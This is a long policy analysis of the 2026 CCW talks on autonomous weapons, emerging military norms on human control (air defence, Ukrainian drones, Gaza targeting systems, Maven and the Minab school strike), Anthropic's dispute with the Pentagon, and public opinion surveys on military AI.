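The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which most commentary treated as the decisive defeat, probably matters less than the choice of the word "instrument". In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty in 2024. That committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW experts have only "an instrument" to write. Their instructions have progressed somewhat, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument, and the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, could reasonably defend this as a step forward. But members left the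 text's legal status open in 2023 and have done so again.

The deletion of "prohibitions and restrictions" is harder to defend. The CCW's full title includes "Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons", so Russia was objecting to a description of the convention's purpose. Without those words, the experts could fulfil their mandate with a text that only restates existing law.

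The outcome also leaves each member with more than one chance to stop a treaty. The experts have to agree on a draft by consensus, and a later meeting then has to agree, also by consensus, that the draft is a protocol and adopt it. Russia or the United States could take part for two years, influence every paragraph, and then refuse at the last step. The CCW adopted its most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, in 2003.

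Accounts of the conference differ over how much the United States is to blame. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, writes that the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text and both got what they wanted. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, reports that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith, while American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible, because the United States wanted consensus, but on a text without legal force. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Because Russia obstructed the talks, the United States never had to veto a treaty mandate itself.

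A Brazilian diplomat explained afterwards that supporters of a treaty accepted the result because they feared leaving with nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could take a more pessimistic view of it (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW.

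### Reasons for and against a treaty

The United States argues that the laws of war already regulate autonomous weapons and that voluntary standards can keep up with the technology. American delegates have argued since 2018 that autonomy can protect civilians, for instance by guiding a weapon more accurately or letting it abort an attack. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its own weapons directive, to the "meaningful human control" that campaigners ask for. It could meet its preferred standard by having a commander decide when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Trump administration also rejects international governance of AI more generally. In October 2026, a month before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

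Russia likewise contends that existing law is sufficient. It argued in an earlier working paper, which it cited at the conference, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its delegates reportedly said in November that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. A new protocol would not bind Russia without its consent, so it is unclear why Russia fought so hard over a verb. It may expect a treaty to bring some stigma even to states that don't join, in which case its resistance is indirect evidence that it takes the norm seriously. But blocking a decision in the CCW does Russia little harm, so it may just see no reason to let the others proceed.

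Israel shares the American view that existing law is enough and that more precise weapons may spare civilians. It abstained on the 2023 resolution and has voted no since 2025. India has long called a binding treaty premature, and it opposed the 2023 resolution partly because it wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto. By 2026 it was no longer among the opponents in New York, which suggests that it objected more to the timing and the forum than to having any rule. India has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders and would be reluctant to accept limits that China escaped.

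American allies are divided over binding rules. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were resisting them, along with the United States. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. These positions seem closer to a treaty than the American one, but France and Germany could also accept much less than a treaty.

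The pro-treaty majority replies that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions. A commander must judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive, and if a program chooses the target after launch, it is unclear who made that judgement about the people who were hit. Most of these governments favour a two-part treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulate the rest. Brazil's delegate told the conference that the weapons were already in use and that governments were late in regulating them.

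Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed more specific rules. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict, and all those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal, with limits on what they target, how long and over what area they operate, and their use where civilians are present. A human would have to supervise them and be able to intervene. The ICRC repeated in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) that governments are responsible for setting rules.

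A ban on targeting people depends on the ethical judgement that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, so it would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The restrictions on time and area address a practical concern, since a missile battery that fires at incoming rockets for ten minutes while its crew watches is much easier to supervise than a drone that searches a city for a day. The American argument about precision is a serious response to the practical concern but barely addresses the ethical one.

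Self-interest may explain some of the support for a treaty, since many of the supporting states could not build advanced autonomous weapons anyway and would gain if stronger states gave them up. Pakistan, an early supporter of a ban, has an obvious interest in limiting what India can deploy. Self-interest explains less about Ireland or New Zealand, which face no such rival. It also does not fit Ukraine, which has strong reasons to want autonomous drones yet was among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. But a government that expects Russia to block a protocol can express willingness without expecting to be bound by it, so such statements are weak evidence of whether it would sign.

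### What China would ban

China's support for a treaty has always depended on what the treaty would cover. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. In a working paper of July 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and proposed banning the first kind. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

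1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures indiscriminately.
5. It learns by itself as it interacts with its surroundings, and may develop abilities beyond what humans expected.

A weapon is unacceptable on China's list only if it meets all five conditions. Suppose an army sends a drone over a valley to find and destroy tanks, and an operator can recall it by radio. The drone identifies, selects and engages its targets without human intervention, so it fits the description of a lethal autonomous weapon in the CCW's rolling text. It is not unacceptable on China's list, because the operator can stop it. It also does not meet two other conditions, because it attacks only tanks and its software does not change during the flight.

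An army is unlikely to want any weapon that meets all five conditions. Commanders have no use for a machine that they cannot stop and that might attack their own troops. A weapon that strikes indiscriminately is already illegal. The condition about learning excludes systems whose makers train them and then freeze the software before deployment. China could therefore accept a ban on these terms and keep every autonomous weapon it is likely to build.

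The other half of China's proposal is more substantive. Under it, an acceptable weapon always remains under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. If binding, those conditions would rule out a drone that kept hunting for targets after an enemy had jammed its radio link. But China has not proposed a way to check compliance, and it has voted cautiously, abstaining in the General Assembly in 2023. According to Bot Mutiny, it was among the states willing to consider a new protocol in November 2026, when Russia's opposition meant that China's willingness would not be tested.

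Agreeing to ban the weapon on China's list would be very weak evidence of restraint, because no one appears to want that weapon. A narrow ban that the major powers accept might still establish that some autonomous weapons are improper, and governments could widen it later. The protocol on blinding lasers is also narrow and has lasted, though it banned weapons that armies were close to having.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

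Governments have discussed AI and nuclear weapons mostly outside the CCW. In July 2022, before that year's NPT review conference, France, Britain and the United States issued a paper on responsible conduct by nuclear powers. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers the warnings and analysis given to the person who orders a launch, as well as the order itself.

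The United States included this wording in the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023 but dropped it from the version that other states endorsed in November. The wording returned in the Seoul blueprint of September 2024, which China declined to endorse. The nuclear paragraph may have been one of China's reasons.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had not made such a statement with the United States before. The statement is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision, not the warnings and analysis that inform it.

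In the autumn of 2025, Mexico and other non-nuclear states brought a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems to the General Assembly's First Committee. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. They may have objected less to human control than to non-nuclear states writing rules for their command systems. Even so, the vote shows that the nuclear powers treat a promise they word themselves differently from one the General Assembly asks of them.

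The United States and China have given only partial signs of renewing their 2024 Lima statement. In December 2024, Congress wrote a commitment to human control over nuclear launch decisions into American defence policy, but China was not involved. American officials said that Trump and Xi discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's account of those talks contains nothing about nuclear launch decisions, so it is not evidence that the two leaders reaffirmed the Lima statement.

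The narrow norm against letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch is probably better established than any other norm on military AI. Four governments, including the United States and China, have endorsed it in words, and no nuclear power openly claims a right to let a computer decide. The norm may even be close to internalised, although self-interest alone could produce the same restraint. The wider norm, covering the systems that inform a launch decision, is still emerging. France, Britain and the United States stated it in 2022, but China has so far agreed only to the narrow norm.

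## What are armed forces coming to treat as acceptable?

While diplomats have argued over the wording of human control, engineers and officers have been deciding how much control to keep. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that these everyday decisions can themselves create norms. If they are right, armed forces may settle how much human control is acceptable before a treaty is agreed.

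### How a routine becomes a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle begins with somebody campaigning for a norm in public, and Wiener's theory of contestation is also mostly about what people say to each other. Bode and Huelss think norms can also form in practices, the regular ways of acting that a group shares. The practices they have in mind are designing, testing, training with and using weapons. Nobody has to propose such a norm, and people may follow it for years without writing it down.

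A fundamental norm is a general, publicly debated standard of right conduct, such as sparing civilians. A procedural norm is a working standard inside an organisation about how to do a task properly. Wiener places fundamental norms at the top and treats procedures as ways of carrying them out. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also determine what a fundamental norm means. A requirement to keep a human in control of a missile system does not specify how many seconds the human needs, what the screen must show, or whether one person may supervise five weapons. The people who design the console have to decide these things, and they will usually do so for speed and reliability, with little debate outside the armed forces.

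An officer may first switch a weapon to automatic because it works better that way, which is the logic of consequences. After years of training, crews may use the automatic mode because that is what a competent crew does, and they are then following the logic of appropriateness. Bode and Huelss describe two kinds of appropriateness that can conflict. The table applies them to a naval gun that shoots down missiles.

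| | Legal-public appropriateness | Procedural-organisational appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is it lawful, and who answers for it? | Does it work, and did the crew follow procedure? |
| Where people settle it | Courts, parliaments, the UN, the press | Design offices, test ranges, training, operations rooms |
| What the operator should do | Understand the target and decide | Watch the system and stop it if it is plainly wrong |
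| The failure people fear most | The gun shoots down an airliner | A missile gets through |

Protecting its own troops is efficient for an army and can also look right to the public at home, so a military routine that protects them can win wide acceptance. Bode and Huelss think this happened with American drone strikes, and cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of them. The poll shows acceptance, but Americans might have approved of killing suspected terrorists by almost any means, whatever routines the air force had developed.

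Bode and Huelss expect competition to spread the new standards, because an army that keeps a person in each decision will seem slow beside one that does not. They also describe resistance inside the armed forces, which are built around control. The United States cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. One writer they quote found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Procedural norms can therefore also favour human control.

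### Forty years of automatic air defence

In the 1960s, navies began to worry about missiles that fly just above the sea and leave a crew very little time to react. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes how designers responded by automating more of the work. The American Phalanx, the Russian AK-630M and the French Crotale can all track and target automatically. The Crotale's operator can override its choice of sensor, but only for a limited time. By one estimate, 89 states now have some type of air defence system.

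The designers needed a faster procedure because a ship might sink while its crew considered each shot. Their solution turned the operator from an active controller into a supervisor, which Bode thinks reduced the operator's role but made it harder. The operator has little to do for long periods and then must act within seconds. Because the software also identifies targets, the operator may not understand why it selected one and may know too little about the surroundings to question the choice.

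Throughout this change, operators did less, but navies could still say that a human was in control because an operator could intervene. The practice also affected official policy. The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons require a special review for autonomous weapons but exempt supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, provided they do not target people. A government that owns such systems is unlikely to accept a definition of human control that those systems would not meet.

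Automatic defence may still be the right choice for a warship on the open sea, where the targets are missiles and few civilians are nearby. Bode worries that governments have come to accept reduced control in general. She bases her analysis of the dangers on three airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and on two cases of friendly fire in Iraq in 2003. The 2020 case only partly fits, because Iranian investigators blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired at a Ukrainian airliner without permission. The crew had poor information, but a person still decided to fire.

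### Is a common practice a norm?

However, a practice can be widespread without anyone thinking it proper. International lawyers distinguish the two in customary law, the unwritten law that binds states, which needs both a general practice and a belief that the law requires or permits it. Only a few states develop the most advanced autonomous weapons, and they have not stated a consistent legal view of how little human involvement is enough.

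Bode and Huelss accept that these practices are not customary law, but argue that norms include more than law. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) distinguishes the international legal order (treaties, resolutions and established custom) from a wider normative order that includes unstated understandings. A practice can change the wider order without changing the law. Her example is the American claim that a state may attack terrorists in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. The claim has not become settled law, but governments have used it to defend drone strikes, and they now agree less about what self-defence permits. Bode adds that not every practice creates a norm. Much depends on how many states, and which ones, take part, and whether a disputed practice becomes accepted is "an open, empirical question".

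That answers the lawyers better than it answers people who distinguish norms from habits by whether a breach draws blame. Bode's definition blurs this distinction because it covers both what people think is right and what they have come to regard as normal. Suppose a naval officer insists on approving every shot by hand and a missile gets through. Other officers would blame him, so automatic fire looks like a norm inside the navy. If a foreign navy gave its crews a full minute to decide, the same officers might think it foolish but would hardly think it had done wrong, so among states automatic fire looks so far more like a tolerated habit than a shared duty.

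Inferring a silent norm from what armies do also risks the circular reasoning that Finnemore and Sikkink warn against. Bode uses public material, including manufacturers' descriptions, which is better evidence of what a weapon allows than of what officers believe they ought to do. Training manuals and disciplinary records would be better evidence of those beliefs. Her evidence does support the narrower claim that existing weapons limit what governments are willing to mean by human control.

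### Ukraine and the last few hundred metres

Loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find a target and then dive into it, raise the same problem on land. Bode counts at least 15 armed forces that have them. The anti-personnel models she examined can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so whoever launches one may not know where or when it will strike. Most manufacturers say a human approves each attack, but many of the weapons seem able to attack without approval.

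Outsiders find it hard to tell whether anyone has used a weapon's ability to attack autonomously. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces linked to the Libyan government had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone to attack retreating fighters autonomously in 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission. Yet Bode found that STM had earlier advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement shows what STM wanted buyers to think the drone could do, but not which mode the Libyan forces used.

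In Ukraine, both sides routinely use autonomy for the last part of a drone's flight. A pilot steers the drone by video until the target is a few hundred metres away, then marks it on the screen. Software then compares each new camera image with the marked one and keeps the drone on course, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst who studied Ukrainian drones in 2025, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit falls from six or seven to fewer than two, which helps explain why hardly any soldiers object.

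With this terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense. But the pilot may be unable to call off the attack, because the jamming that makes the software necessary also blocks an order to stop. Armies have long accepted this limit in other weapons, such as the Javelin anti-tank missile, which has been in American service since 1996 and can't be recalled after launch.

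Drones that look for their own targets would be a larger change. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that carried a small computer for finding and selecting targets by itself, though this is one side's account of its enemy's equipment. Ukrainian companies have been developing similar abilities. If such drones become common, the procedural norm will have moved from a person marking the target to a person choosing the area to search, probably without any government announcing it.

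### Target lists in Gaza

Armed forces use AI decision-support systems earlier, when people are still deciding what to attack. The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses one called the Gospel to suggest targets such as buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, in *+972 Magazine*. Six Israeli intelligence officers had told him that it scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

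The officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten. At that error rate, the full list would have contained some 3,700 people marked by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules require an analyst to verify each target independently.

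Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot verify the 20-second figure. But both sides accept that a human approved the attacks, and the army affirmed in its reply the public standard that the human's check must be real. If the officers were telling the truth, their units had developed a different standard, under which a quick look was enough, and they could do so without anyone rejecting human control.

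Bode explains such behaviour partly by automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, and partly by action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. She treats the reported cases from Israel, Ukraine and the United States as representative of a wider trend. That may be too confident, because journalists mostly investigate systems that people already suspect of causing harm, and an army that used its software slowly and carefully would get much less attention.

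### Maven and the war on Iran

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project to analyse drone video and now combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes officers planning strikes by clicking and dragging, doing in minutes what used to take hours or days. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026.

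Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was used inside Maven, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. We can't tell from that figure alone how carefully people checked them. Fifty officers sharing the list over 24 hours would each have had more than an hour per target, while five would each have had about seven minutes. The Pentagon has not said how many people did the work.

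### The school in Minab

On the first day of that war, an American attack destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Other counts go as high as 175.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran could be responsible. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The school shares a block with buildings used by the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and was once part of their base.

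Several reports suggest that the Pentagon had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. Semafor notes that satellite pictures showed new walls and a newly added separate entrance. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site years before. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, the analyst's note never reached the people planning the strike because the computer systems involved did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that three sources told CNN officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. These accounts come from unnamed officials, but they agree that the information was out of date and that nobody corrected it in time.

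People disagree much more about the part AI played. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. According to the Oman Observer's reprint of that report, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers. Semafor's sources blamed people for giving Maven old data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company but had no inside knowledge, thought the main problem was how close the school was to a military site (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

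In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing officials involved in the inquiry. Vedomosti (2026), a Russian newspaper, summarises the causes Bloomberg gave as old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

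Most of these statements could be true together. People may have left an old entry in a database, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer may have approved it without a fresh look. It is unclear whether a slower process would have caught the error, though the satellite pictures and the analyst's note suggest that it could have. But American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of bad maps and an outdated database, without AI, and commanders planning a surprise attack have reasons to hurry regardless of the software they use.

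The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) explains that the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. The Americans had aimed at the school building, though they may have wrongly believed it was military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. An honest mistake about a building is therefore not a complete defence if a reasonable check would have corrected it.

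By late October, the Pentagon had still not published its own report on the Minab school. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that the general in charge of the review submitted a first version in April and that the regional command kept it. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that advisers to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth wanted to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

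Washington has not claimed that a school is a proper target, so it is not openly disputing the fundamental norm of sparing civilians. The procedural norm is harder to see. It should tell an officer who receives a recommendation from Maven how recent the evidence must be and who has to check it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, other armed forces cannot tell whether it thinks its staff broke the rules at Minab or the rules themselves were inadequate.

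### The rules that armed forces write for themselves

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have explained that the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. They also distinguish judgement over the use of force from manual control of the weapon, so a commander's decision to launch can be enough.

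The directive also sets more specific requirements:

- Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask an operator for instructions.
- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and senior officials must approve them again before units receive them.
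- The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

Human Rights Watch once called the 2012 version of the directive the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Bode and Huelss agree with critics who thought this was a misreading, because the directive contained a waiver and its ten-year expiry date was routine. The directive sets out how to get permission to build an autonomous weapon. This still constrains developers, because a careless project can fail the tests and officials have to sign their names. In December 2024 Congress strengthened the constraint a little by requiring annual reports on approvals and waivers.

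The directive has a large gap, however, because it regulates weapons and Maven is not one. An officer can use AI to list targets and then strike them with ordinary missiles, without the special review that an autonomous weapon needs. The laws of war and the usual targeting rules still apply, but in 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that Bloomberg's sources counted staffing cuts among the causes of the Minab strike. The headline goes further than those sources, who named AI as only one of several causes.

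The Trump administration's main change in early 2026 was an attempt to stop suppliers from adding their own restrictions on how the military uses AI. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The 2023 directive, including its rule about human judgement, stayed in force, and OpenAI cited it in its agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February.

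China and Russia have published much less. In a paper to the UN in December 2021, China called on governments to keep such weapons under human control, but its armed forces have not published a procedure like the American one. Chinese military writing on "intelligentised" warfare stresses deciding faster than the enemy, which favours less human control. Russia told the CCW experts in 2023 that its defence ministry had adopted a concept for weapons that use AI. Russia accepts that humans should keep control, and holds that each state should choose the form of that control.

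In practice, all three governments endorse human control but largely let their own armed forces decide what it requires. The American rules are easier to criticise because outsiders can read them, but this does not show whether Chinese or Russian commanders have more or fewer scruples than American ones.

### Can a supplier hold the line?

Private companies make much of the software, so they could in principle refuse to supply it for uses they think wrong. Thousands of Google employees protested against the original Maven project in 2018, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

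Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a stronger test, because armed forces were already using its model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was available on classified networks. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree and threatened to label it a risk to the military supply chain if it did not.

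The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how armed forces use their tools, and that a commander cannot depend on a company that might object during an operation. Officials also said they had no plans for either of the forbidden uses. The democratic argument is serious, since nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and a company with different views could use the same power to block something the public wanted.

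Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that the law did not yet prevent. He also said that today's models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. In Bode and Huelss's terms, the objection to surveillance rests on a fundamental norm, while the objection to autonomous weapons is mostly procedural and so would weaken as the models improved, unlike the view that a machine should never decide to kill.

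Anthropic refused to change its terms. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Claude was still in use in Maven when the war on Iran began the next day.

Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful punishment for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order under a different law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while the case continued. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits on military use.

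The Pentagon had alternatives. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "any lawful use" standard. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Trump's order, and said that it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording on weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so a change in policy could loosen it. Still, OpenAI evidently thought it needed to show that it had limits, and the Pentagon agreed to mention them. This is some evidence that AI companies share an expectation of such limits, but the expectation is weak, because the Pentagon could punish the company that insisted on its own terms and hire one that did not.

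Suppliers have more power when a customer cannot easily replace them, or when they all refuse. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. Israeli officials could look for another provider, but moving large amounts of data takes time, so the cutoff at least made the surveillance harder. No big supplier has comparable control over a small program that steers a drone towards a tank.

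Anthropic's limits also permitted the most important use of its model in Iran, which was to suggest 1,000 targets in a day. A person approved the targets, so Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon by the company's definition.

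## Do the public, officers and researchers think AI weapons are out of bounds?

A refusal like Anthropic's is easier to sustain when many other people share the objection. A norm against AI weapons depends on people who would be shocked to learn that a machine had chosen whom to kill. They might be voters whom a president fears, or officers and engineers who would refuse to give the order or write the software.

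Public attitudes may also matter in law. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a weapon. Human Rights Watch cited it against autonomous weapons in 2012, and in 2013 Charli Carpenter checked whether the public did oppose them. She reports in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that about 55 per cent of American adults did, as did most of the military personnel she surveyed.

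### Principle and performance

Researchers call an objection to a weapon contingent if a change in circumstances would remove it. For example, someone who thinks that the software will mistake farmers for fighters will drop the objection if the software improves. An objection that disappears once a rival has the weapon is also contingent. Someone who thinks that only a human being may decide to kill has a non-contingent, or principled, objection, which no improvement in the software will answer. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether they care about the weapon's inherent character or its results.

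This distinction resembles the one between the logics of appropriateness and consequences, but doesn't match it exactly. Someone who thinks it deeply improper to kill civilians carelessly may therefore accept an autonomous weapon once it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. That person is following a norm, but one about sparing civilians rather than about machines.

### Nine countries in early 2026

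*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed recent comparison. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal: studying satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

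The table gives average ratings for three of these uses. The last column gives average agreement, also out of 7, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Satellite images | Air-strike targets | Autonomous defence system | "Machines should never..." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
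| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system had the lowest average rating in every country, but only in Britain was that average below 4, the midpoint of the scale. This is hard to reconcile with the answers in the last column. Spaniards agreed very strongly that machines should never decide about life and death, but they rated a machine that does so as fairly appropriate.

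The wording probably explains some of this. The question described a defence system that attacks enemy units, with no civilians involved, and some people may have thought that whoever switched it on was still in control. Governments similarly exempt automatic ship defences from their rules on autonomous weapons. Many people also didn't answer the question. In Britain, 934 people responded to the statement about machines, but only 767 rated the autonomous system. People with stronger principled objections were more likely to skip all six military questions, so the averages may overstate acceptance a little.

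Respondents were much more accepting of decision-support systems. The average rating for identifying air-strike targets, which is roughly what Maven and the Gospel do, was above the midpoint in all nine countries. The fieldwork ended two days after the strike on the school in Minab, so we can learn almost nothing from the survey about how the strike affected opinion.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that belief in AI's benefits to society was the strongest predictor of support, both across all six uses and for the autonomous system alone. Across the six uses, people who were one standard deviation more convinced of those benefits gave ratings 0.63 points higher, other things being equal. A similar difference in hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, went with ratings 0.23 points higher. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy didn't extend to military AI in general. It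 went with ratings 0.17 points lower for the autonomous system, but made practically no difference across all six uses (−0.02).

People who saw more risk in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents think their country can't leave a dangerous technology to its enemies, or that they simply regard AI as important. The wording of the questions could also explain the result. Agreement gave a high score on every question about benefits and risks, and some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show which explanation is right, or that optimism about AI causes support for its military use.

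Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within them. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia tended to be more supportive. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States tended to be more supportive.

### Polls that ask about "killer robots"

Earlier polls found much more opposition. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports on a survey of 18,795 adults, conducted in late 2018 for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Sixty-one per cent opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it. Opposition was highest in Turkey (78 per cent), while half of Indian respondents were in favour. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) also found 61 per cent opposed,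 across 28 countries.

In the 2018 poll, 72 per cent of Germans opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2026, Germans' average rating of the autonomous defence system was slightly above the midpoint. Opinion may have shifted after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the two questions differ too much to tell. The 2018 pollsters told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the weapons' moral implications, but didn't say what the weapons would be used against.

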